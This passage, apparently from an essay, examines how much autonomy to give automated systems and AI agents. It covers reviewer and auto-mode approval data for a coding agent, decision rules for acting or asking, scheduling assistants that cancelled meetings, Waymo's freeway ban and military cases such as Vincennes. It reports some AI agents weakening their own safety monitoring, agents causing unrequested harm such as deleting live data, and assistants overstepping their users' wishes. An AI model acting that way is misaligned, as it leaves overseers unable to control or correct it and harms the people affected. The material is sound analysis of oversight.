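|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Clock, music box | Airbag |

A digital camera sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, but the photographer still chooses the subject and the moment, checks the result on the screen, and can change the settings. An airbag is also highly automated, but it leaves people no control because it has to inflate before anyone could decide whether it should.

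The camera works as an example because the person and the machine make different decisions. Shneiderman has shown with it that losing decisions is not the same as losing control, if control means the ability to make a system's behavior follow one's intentions. He has not refuted the claim that a person loses each decision she gives away, since a photographer who lets the camera choose the focus does not choose it herself.

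Giving up a decision sometimes increases a person's control. A driver whose car has anti-lock brakes no longer decides the brake pressure at each wheel, but she can steer while braking hard. She has no reason to regret this, because she cared about the pressure only as a way of stopping safely.

The database agent is a harder case. An engineer can let it decide the order in which it searches the records, since only the speed of the search matters to her. But she also cares which records it assigns to the same customer, because getting that right is the purpose of the job. If she delegates that decision and the agent uses a bad rule, she has lost control of something she cares about, even if she can still change many other settings.

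### Designing for correction

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed a method for designing machines that people can work with closely, which they set out in 2014 and called coactive design. The designer breaks a task into steps and asks, for each one, who can do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. The answers become requirements for the machine, under three headings:

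- A machine is observable if people can see the parts of its state and knowledge that matter to their work.
- It is predictable if they can foretell its actions well enough to plan around them.
- It is directable if they can influence what it does while the work is under way.

Suppose the search robot has to lift a slab. It marks where it will grip and shows the path its arm will take. The operator sees that the grip is too close to a crack and drags the marker 20 centimetres to the left, and the robot recalculates the lift. The robot still does nearly all the work, and the operator corrects the one thing she could see better than it could. If she could only approve or refuse, she would have to keep refusing until the robot proposed a grip she liked.

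Displays of a robot's reasons and predictions help with the first two requirements. People also need directability to use that knowledge to control the robot, and a designer can improve directability without reducing the robot's autonomy in the rest of the task.

A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, used this approach in a disaster-response robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team won the simulated round in 2013. This is encouraging, but the result doesn't show how much of the win was due to the method and how much to the team's skill.

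Close cooperation can also make work slower or worse. Bainbridge pointed out that if a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them at a pace and by methods that the person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator kept making the decisions and also had to check the computer. An agent that paused to show an engineer every record it was about to merge would be highly observable and directable, but the job would probably take longer than merging the records by hand.

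### What users of AI agents do

Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show what people do when they can choose how much to delegate. Until August 2026, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9% (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping). Interruptions should have fallen if people who delegated more just cared less about control. Anthropic thinks experienced users moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

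This supports Shneiderman's side less strongly than it first appears to. Users who approve each action can correct the agent when it asks, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

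The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This is useful, but it makes part of the user's control depend on the agent recognising when it needs help. On Anthropic's wider service for developers, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. An AI model made these estimates and tended to overstate human involvement.

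The trade-off claim also assumes that approving each action gives people control. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

Most individual actions are harmless, so a 97% approval rate could be sensible. To find out whether it was, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one of the requests they saw with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

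These testers were in the loop for every action, which is supposed to give people the most control, but most of them behaved like the person who presses a button when a bulb lights up. Their attention appears to have faded much as Bainbridge would predict, but from having too many decisions to make rather than too few.

The company gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. The program blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the commands it allowed, so both checks together would have caught 943. A person who had delegated these approvals to the program would have gained almost nothing by also reviewing the commands.

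The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer protecting her company's data. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

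Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people choose the mode to suit the job. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will involve serious harm more often simply because the work in them is more dangerous.

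That engineer keeps control of the decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic and gives up those he was probably approving by reflex. Rejections of plans suggest that other users could do something similar, since people seem to consider a plan more carefully than the fortieth command they are asked to approve. Reviewing plans also keeps people involved in choosing what to do, as Onnasch and colleagues advised. However, users may have rejected some plans only because they were inconvenient, and an otherwise sensible plan to merge duplicate records can contain a disastrous rule for finding them.

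Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. An engineer who sees one request a day will probably read it more carefully than she would read the fiftieth request of an afternoon. But she will also have had less practice judging what the requested command does, and neither the approval figures nor the experiment measured how quickly that skill fades.

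## How to choose a level of autonomy for a situation

An engineer who lets an AI agent work alone on most code, but checks each command it runs on live infrastructure, is matching its autonomy to the situation. Most people do this intuitively, but they can also do it explicitly by estimating how much harm a mistake would do, whether the person or the agent is more likely to make it, and how much time and effort it would take to involve a person.

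### What pushes the choice

Serious harm is a reason to involve a person, especially if nobody can undo it. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository with one that sends control commands to a chemical process. Engineers can restore the earlier code, but they can't undo a reaction. At permission level A3, the coding agent may therefore act without approval, but the chemical process agent may need approval for every command.

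A shortage of time can justify more autonomy, even when the stakes are very high. Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez, in their chapter of Williams and Scharre's book, describe a system on the F-16 fighter that takes over when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It overrides the pilot's control inputs, and it also acts if the pilot does nothing. It doesn't wait for approval because the pilot would have no time to give it. The first officially reported save on a mission came in November 2014, and by February 2015 more than 440 F-16s carried the system.

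The right level can also change during a single task. Theunissen and Suarez describe a plan for keeping remotely piloted aircraft away from other traffic. While a possible conflict is some way off, a display shows the pilot which manoeuvres would avoid it, and the pilot picks one or waits. Predictions that far ahead produce many false alarms, which the pilot can rule out by talking to air traffic control. When less than a minute remains, the aircraft takes evasive action by itself.

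A poor communication link sets a minimum level of autonomy, because the machine has to do something when nobody can reach it. For a drone, that minimum can be as simple as climbing to try to regain the signal.

A machine's error rate means little without the person's to compare it with. Aviation engineers make this comparison for automatic landings, which must cause no more than one catastrophic accident in a billion landings. In one arrangement, the pilot must decide, before the aircraft descends below 100 feet, whether the runway is in the right place to continue. The safety analysis assumes that this decision cuts the risk tenfold, so the equipment alone can have an accident rate of one in 100 million landings.

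Other organisations should check how many dangerous actions their reviewers catch before assuming that review reduces risk that much. The paid testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the agent issued such commands outside a test, that review would reduce the risk by a factor of only about 1.16.

An unfamiliar situation is usually a reason to involve a person. Theunissen and Suarez agree with a conclusion from 1993 that people are worth keeping in such systems because they can use judgement when something unexpected happens. AI models have become far more capable since Theunissen and Suarez wrote, so this advantage may have shrunk. The person's error rate is also uncertain in a new situation. The search robot's operator may judge unfamiliar rubble well, but only if she can see it on her video.

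A busy operator replies later and makes more mistakes, so a machine has less reason to ask her for a decision when her workload is high. The machine's questions add to that workload, so each extra question can make her answers to the others worse.

Some organisations combine factors like these into a score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes that an assessor rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve factors, including how many people a mistake could affect and whether anyone could reverse it. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, because an average could hide a severe danger. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages only 1.17, which would look like low risk.

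The rule is coarse, though. Long-term memory also scores a 3, so an agent that remembers its user's preferred date format is in the same tier as one that makes irreversible payments. And because the tier describes the whole agent, it doesn't determine whether the agent's next action needs a person's approval.

### A rule for acting or asking

For a single action, a designer can compare expected losses. An expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by what the error would cost. The machine should act alone when

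expected loss from machine error < expected loss from human error + cost of delay + cost of attention

When a machine asks a person a question, the team loses whatever it could have gained while the machine waits for an answer, and the person gets less of their other work done.

Eric Horvitz and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind in 1999. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) compares it with simpler rules, including one that has the machine ask the operator whenever it is uncertain and another that has it ask whenever a mistake could do significant harm. Neither accounts for whether asking would help. A robot may be unable to tell which of two doors leads to a survivor, but if the operator can't tell either, asking her only wastes time.

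Suppose the search robot must choose between two gaps in the rubble. The numbers here are invented. A wrong move carries a penalty of 100, which could stand for minutes of lost searching, and the robot picks the wrong gap 10% of the time. The operator errs 3% of the time if she can see the robot's reasons and 8% if she can't.

| Situation | Robot acts alone | Robot asks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
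| Operator sees the reasons, and a reply costs 4 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 3% × 100 + 4 = 7 | Ask |
| Operator sees the reasons, and a reply costs 10 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 3% × 100 + 10 = 13 | Act |
| Operator can't see the reasons, and a reply costs 4 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 8% × 100 + 4 = 12 | Act |

In the last row, the operator is still a better judge than the robot, but her better judgment reduces the loss by only 2, while getting her reply adds 4. Poor understanding has removed the benefit of asking her. The fire service could improve the operator's screen instead of giving the robot more autonomy. Displaying the reasons lowers the loss from the best available choice from 10 to 7, a reduction of 3 for every decision of this kind.

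More generally, asking is worthwhile if it costs less than

cost of an error × (machine's error rate − person's error rate)

If a wrong move does 100 units of harm, and the robot errs 10% of the time and the operator 3%, asking her prevents an average of 100 × (0.10 − 0.03), or 7, units of harm. The robot should therefore ask if doing so causes no more than 7 units of harm itself. If a wrong move did 1,000 units of harm, that limit would rise to 70. Higher stakes favour asking only when the person errs less often than the machine. If the operator chose the wrong gap 12% of the time, raising the stakes would strengthen the case for not asking her.

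The same comparison can justify preventing a person from intervening. Theunissen and Suarez suggest that designers consider locking out the pilot's override once a mistaken intervention is more likely to cause an accident than letting the machine continue, as in the very last phase of an automatic landing. This is sensible if the designers know both probabilities well, but if they have underestimated how often the machine fails, the pilot will be unable to override it in the failures they didn't expect.

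The rule treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10. That may be acceptable for search time but not for lives. The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. When the database agent works without approval, the company saves its engineer's attention, but customers may lose their records. Some machines, such as certain autonomous weapons in the United States, also need official approval before anyone may make this calculation.

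Another weakness is that the rule considers one decision at a time. An operator whom the robot never asks gets no practice, and her error rate may rise from 3% towards 8%. It can therefore be worth asking her some questions that the rule would leave to the robot.

### When nobody knows the error rates

The operator can't look up how often the robot will be wrong in a building it has never entered, but she may not need an exact figure. If a wrong move is 25 times as bad as having to answer a question, it is better for the robot to ask her whenever its error rate is more than 4 percentage points above hers.

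Suppose a person errs 3% of the time and thinks the robot's error rate is either 5% or 20%. Asking her has an expected loss of 7 in both cases. If the robot's rate is 5%, acting without asking has an expected loss of 5, so an unnecessary question adds 2. If the rate is 20%, acting has an expected loss of 20, so failing to ask adds 13. The robot should therefore ask unless she is more than 87% sure that the lower rate is correct. Uncertainty about the robot's error rate is often a reason to ask, because too much trust can lead to a larger loss than too little.

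Testing narrows the range of plausible error rates slowly. A robot that errs 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of getting ten moves in a row right. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 7%, a tester would need to see about 42 correct moves in a row. For an error rate below one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000. No test programme could demonstrate a rate as low as one accident in a billion landings through test landings alone.

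Theunissen and Suarez point out that engineers can simulate a function faster than real time and collect a great deal of data if no person takes part in it, whereas trials with a person have to run at human speed. It can therefore be easier to gather evidence for a fully automatic system than for one with a supervisor, although the evidence covers only conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

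Organisations also tend to overlook the person's error rate. Scerri and colleagues assumed that users' answers were always correct. This was reasonable for their software, which asked people about their own plans, but it would not be for an engineer approving her fiftieth command of the afternoon.

A designer who has only rough estimates can vary them and see whether the choice changes. Scerri and colleagues did this and found that small changes around the values they were using made little difference to what their software did, but small changes around other values altered its behaviour dramatically. A designer whose estimates fall in such a sensitive range needs better estimates or a more cautious default.

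### Who decides

A designer can fix the level in advance, an operator can choose it during the task, or the system can choose it for itself.

Zheng and colleagues give companies a procedure for choosing an agent's level of autonomy in advance. Assessors first work out the highest level of permission that the agent's capability could support. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they consider a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even when a person starts every task, the company has to redesign the application. Designers can also build in what Safin and Balta call checkpoints, where the agent always stops for review, however confident it is, so an auditor can see from the design where people check the work.

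The designer has to choose where to put checkpoints without seeing the situation, so the agent stops even for the hundredth routine case but continues through a dangerous step that nobody foresaw.

The operator can change the level of autonomy in response to what is happening now. If she feels an aftershock, she can tell the robot to ask before every move. But choosing a level is one more job, and she is most likely to need to do it when she is already busy.

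A system that chooses its own level of autonomy spares the operator from having to choose it. Safin and Balta use the word escalation for a pause that the agent starts because its confidence is low, its inputs conflict or the case falls outside its scope. Escalation lets the agent handle ordinary cases alone, but it works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A drone that confidently tracks a ball it has mistaken for a person, for example, can't recognize its error. An agent also loses its users' trust if it escalates too often or too vaguely.

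Experiments have not shown whether the operator or the system is better at choosing the level of autonomy. Nathan Bailey and colleagues tested both in 2006 with a laboratory task that combined tracking, watching gauges and managing resources. In one version, the computer switched the tracking between manual and automatic according to the participant's brain activity. In the other, participants switched it themselves. Those who did the switching reported a higher workload and were less aware of the gauge settings than those whose computer did it. The researchers ran the two versions as separate experiments, which weakens the comparison.

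In a 2012 study by Juergen Sauer and colleagues, 36 people ran a simulated industrial process, partly in loud noise. Some chose the level of automation themselves, while for others the system changed it in response to events or to how well they were doing. No method clearly led to better performance. People who chose for themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation depended on their own performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

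Letting the system choose may therefore save effort but make people feel less involved. The main worry about letting the database agent decide when it needs approval is that it could misjudge its own competence, and neither experiment tested an AI agent that could make that mistake.

The designer, the operator and the system can share the decision. The designer sets a maximum, and the operator adjusts the level below it. The system may lower its own autonomy at any time, but may raise it only as the designer has specified, for example when the communication link fails. Raising autonomy is more restricted because an unjustified action may do much more harm than an unnecessary question, which usually just wastes some time.

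### The assistants that cancelled meetings

Scerri and colleagues learned how hard it is for software to choose its own level of autonomy when they gave members of their research group at the University of Southern California software assistants in 2000. Each assistant, called Friday, could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user to give a talk and order lunch. Its hardest regular decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. It could ask the user, who normally knew best, but the user might not reply while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

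The first version learned from examples when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited for as long as the user took to answer, so the researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which it decided for itself. Several failures followed, two of them at Tambe's expense:

- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
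- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everybody else.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The five-minute limit had the assistant act when it got no reply, although it was no better at deciding after five minutes than before. The limit also didn't distinguish between a minor mistake, such as a short postponement, and a serious one, such as cancelling on the director.

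The researchers replaced this with transfer-of-control strategies, which are plans for passing a decision between the human and the agent. H means the human has control of the decision, A means the agent makes it, and D means the agent changes the schedule to allow more time. The plan that had failed was H(5)A, which means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide". HDA means "ask the human, postpone the meeting if there is no reply, and decide only if there is still no reply".

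To compare strategies, the assistant estimates how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to reply by a given time, what waiting costs the group, and what it would cost and gain by postponing. Scerri and colleagues draw some general conclusions from the mathematics:

- The agent should take a decision back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own.
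- If the cost of waiting rises steadily and a reply stays equally likely from one moment to the next, the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely.
- Buying time helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Somebody who almost always replies at once doesn't need the extra time, and somebody who almost never replies won't use it.

The search robot needs a plan like this when its link is fading. Suppose the operator can see its reasons and waiting for her costs 4, but there is only a probability *r* that her reply arrives before the robot has to move. If it doesn't arrive, the robot has paid for the wait and must choose alone. The expected cost of asking is

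4 + 3*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 14 − 7*r*

The expected loss from asking, 14 − 7*r*, is less than 10, the loss from acting at once, only if *r* is above about 57%. If the link delivers a reply half the time, the robot should act at once. But suppose it can first back up to a doorway with a better signal, which adds 1 to the loss and raises the chance of a reply to 90%. The expected loss is then 1 + 14 − 6.3, or 8.7, so the robot should back up and ask. It would miss this option if it compared only acting at once with asking from where it is.

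In the office study, the best plan depended on the circumstances. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model's value for deciding alone was 14.8, compared with 41.9 for asking and then deciding if there was no reply, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive role and was away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone.

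Ten people used the new assistants heavily between June and December 2000, and the software monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the earlier disasters. Their mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes sooner than necessary.

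This is good evidence that the approach could work in daily life, though the designers were judging their own software and were among its users. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their assistant registered them as late and postponed the meeting.

Users could overrule the calculation by setting limits. Some forbade their assistants to move a meeting to lunchtime. Users could also require the assistant to ask them whenever they were in their office just before a meeting, because they knew they would always answer then. The user could state this in one rule, while a designer would have had trouble learning it from data.

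The elaborate planning was unnecessary for one job, deciding when to stop taking bids from people willing to give a talk. Conditions hardly varied from week to week, so three lines of code that always followed the same strategy did about as well. A company whose database agent repeats the same job every night may also need only a simple rule, as long as the company notices when the job changes.

### Permissions that grow and shrink

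Many organisations now start an AI agent with tight permissions and relax them as it proves reliable. Amazon Web Services, for example, advises customers to begin with mandatory human oversight and to build agents that drop to a lower level of autonomy when they detect a security problem.

This is practical when error rates are unknown, because the company collects evidence while a person can still catch mistakes. But a good record justifies only the permission that the company tested. If the database agent merges about 300 pairs of records in a row without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% of such merges wrong. The company has still learned very little about whether to let the agent delete backups. Replacing the agent's model with a newer one also makes much of the record out of date.

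The record may also make the agent look better than it is if its reviewer approves nearly everything, so the company needs to check a sample of results afterwards, including some that nobody questioned.

The wording of a permission also matters. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

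Regulators can also withdraw permission. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. Driverless cars had entered work zones before. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) also describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break.

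On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" there (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The cars could still use surface streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026).

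California banned Waymo's taxis from freeways but let them keep driving elsewhere without a human driver, so they remained at level 4 on the scale for cars. The restriction makes sense because a crash at freeway speed does more harm, and the car has less time to react and fewer safe places to stop. City streets have construction closures too, so the ban does not solve the problem of cars driving into them. It mainly makes the consequences less severe while Waymo works on a fix.

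The cars could not have made this decision, since they had driven into the closures. Passengers had no practical way to make it either. Someone outside the vehicle had to look at several incidents together to see that freeway driving had to be treated differently from city driving.

According to Potter, this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California because of safety problems, so the company had already restored this permission once. Before anyone restores it again, they will need to know how many closures the cars have encountered and how many they handled correctly, because a month without an incident proves little if the cars encountered only a few closures.

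## The military case for autonomy and its record of failures

California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways because people can drive there themselves, but armed forces often can't fall back on people doing the work. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in an endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) why the US Navy had sent one of its most capable cruisers to the Persian Gulf. Iran could launch a Silkworm missile at a few minutes' notice, and the missile would reach a ship in seconds. The cruiser's Aegis system of radars, computers and missiles could react quickly and track many targets at once.

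### Speed, jamming and manpower

The US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, use automation for the same reason. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says a computer identifies the target and calculates an intercept point before launch. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, says the system has "automated operations" that a person can override.

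Speed is also an argument for autonomy in attack. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that a force gains an advantage by sensing, deciding and acting faster than its enemy, and that direct human control takes this advantage away. This argument is weaker than the one for missile defence, where the incoming missile sets a fixed deadline. Two armies trying to decide faster than each other could keep removing people from decisions without either gaining an advantage.

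Militaries also want autonomy because unmanned systems can lose their radio link to the operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this link the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Enemy jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the earth can break it, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

Drones also take a lot of people to operate. A single small attack drone can need three to six, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to decide on the strike, so flying 100 drones at once would take 300 to 600 people. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war.

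Only some of these arguments support letting a machine choose whom to kill. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone navigate by itself and keep aiming at a target its operator has already chosen. A shortage of people supports automating the flying, but the commander who decides on the strike is only one of the three to six people needed, so automating that decision saves little labour. The strongest case for letting a machine fire without approval is still defence against fast missiles.

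The United States is nevertheless investing in many kinds of autonomy. In September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers.

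Commanders also need these weapons to do what they intended. A drone that strikes the wrong building wastes the attack, and one that strikes its own side harms the force it was meant to help. Even CSIS, which wants the United States to move faster, says that as the armed forces expand their use of autonomous systems, they must learn how those systems behave and where they fail.

### Mission command

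Armies already have a method, called mission command, for giving subordinates freedom while keeping them to a common purpose. A commander states the purpose of an operation and the result she wants, and her subordinates choose the means. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its philosophy of command.

A commander might tell a lieutenant to hold a bridge until noon so that a convoy can cross. If the convoy takes another road, the lieutenant can move to protect it there, because he knows why he was holding the bridge. Military doctrine calls this disciplined initiative, which means acting independently within the commander's intent.

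Hepworth and colleagues think commanders could direct machines in much the same way. They took six common principles of mission command and revised Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether each could apply to a machine.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
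| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

A fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the revised answers. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The robot tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

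The robot's decision was sensible, since the soldier needed surgery urgently. But Hepworth and colleagues wrote the ending themselves, so the story shows what they hope for rather than what a real machine would do. The same freedom would be more dangerous in an armed robot. Suppose its orders are to stop an enemy column but not to fire into a village, and it loses contact with its commander as the column enters the village. If it is allowed to exceed limits whenever the mission seems to require that, it could fire. The commander would have to specify which limits it can relax and which it must never break.

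A good lieutenant would probably know the difference without an explanation, because he shares his commander's training and much of her culture, and he could face a court martial for getting it wrong. If he misreads an order, he usually endangers only his own unit, but a fault in shared software could make hundreds of robots make the same mistake.

The answer on risk also overstates what machines can do. A robot can estimate the risk of a route better than a tired officer, but it can't be held responsible for the result, so the commander still has to accept the risk. The comparison with mission command therefore works best for tasks like driving to a hospital, where a commander can express most of her intent as a destination and a few measurable limits.

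### "Human command" instead of "human control"

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command" as the standard for military machines. Devitt introduced the phrase in 2023 for instructions that commanders write in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care. In Hepworth and colleagues' 2026 version, a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission, and the machine decides how to carry it out. The machine may also divide the mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

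Critics of human control argue that it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They add that constant supervision depends on radio links, which the enemy can attack.

This criticism applies to some definitions of control but not others. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions, a machine can be under human control without anyone supervising it during its mission, provided it reliably follows the right reasons and a commander understands it well enough to answer for what it does. The change matters more for Roff and Moyes, who want a human legal judgement about each attack. A robot that hands parts of its mission to other robots could carry out attacks that no person had considered individually.

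Human command also needs good communication, one of the three main requirements that Hepworth and colleagues list. They want the robot to confirm that it has understood the commander's intent and to discuss its plans with her. It can do both before it sets off, but once the enemy jams the link, the commander can only rely on what she told it earlier and what the designers built in.

Proponents of military autonomy also argue that there is no real gap in accountability, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. That chain identifies people who could take responsibility, but it doesn't ensure that any of them could have foreseen what the machine would do.

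### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all roughly 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly throughout.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turns threw books and loose equipment around the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared.

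The Department of Defense reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, approaching | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | A supervisor saw a military code and reported a possible F-14 |
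| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; an officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire, and the ship kept sending radio warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and the captain decided to fire |
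| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The missiles launched; several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

The F-14 report was probably based on a signal from a different aircraft. The supervisor's equipment sent signals requesting an identifying code from aircraft and received replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off and didn't adjust the distance for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still set to receive replies from the airfield while the airliner flew away. Investigators think a military aircraft on the ground replied.

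It is less clear why an operator reported a descent when his own screen showed a climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he expected an attack and unconsciously made the data fit that expectation. He may also have confused distance with altitude, or called out falling distances that others took for altitudes. The senior air-defence officer passed the reports to the captain without glancing at his own screen, which would have shown that they were wrong.

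The captain had little time to discover the error. The investigators found that he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that the captain had about four minutes, with less than one minute for the final decision. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

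The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers' data. In this case, people replaced the computers' accurate measurements with inaccurate ones, which is strong evidence against assuming that people will correct a machine.

But a computer with orders to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came too close might also have shot down the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and this one was approaching from a military airfield without answering warnings. Crowe doubted that the false altitude was decisive, although Crist thought it might have been pivotal.

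The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking the aircraft. Its captain correctly decided that it was no threat, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner. The Sides's crew had an easier job, because they weren't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading for them.

The US military was investigating itself and didn't have the airliner's flight recorder, so its conclusion that Iran bore much of the blame warrants some caution. The evidence that the crew misread the data is much firmer, because it comes from the ship's tapes and the crew of the Sides also saw the aircraft climbing.

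### Patriot, 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had wrongly identified the jet as a threat, and its crew accepted the identification. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

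Patriot's computer classified objects by how they flew and whether they answered a radio query with a friendly code. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its path matched the computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The profile was very broad because it covered many types of these missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

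The battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried it and got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power loss that the airmen were not warned about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.

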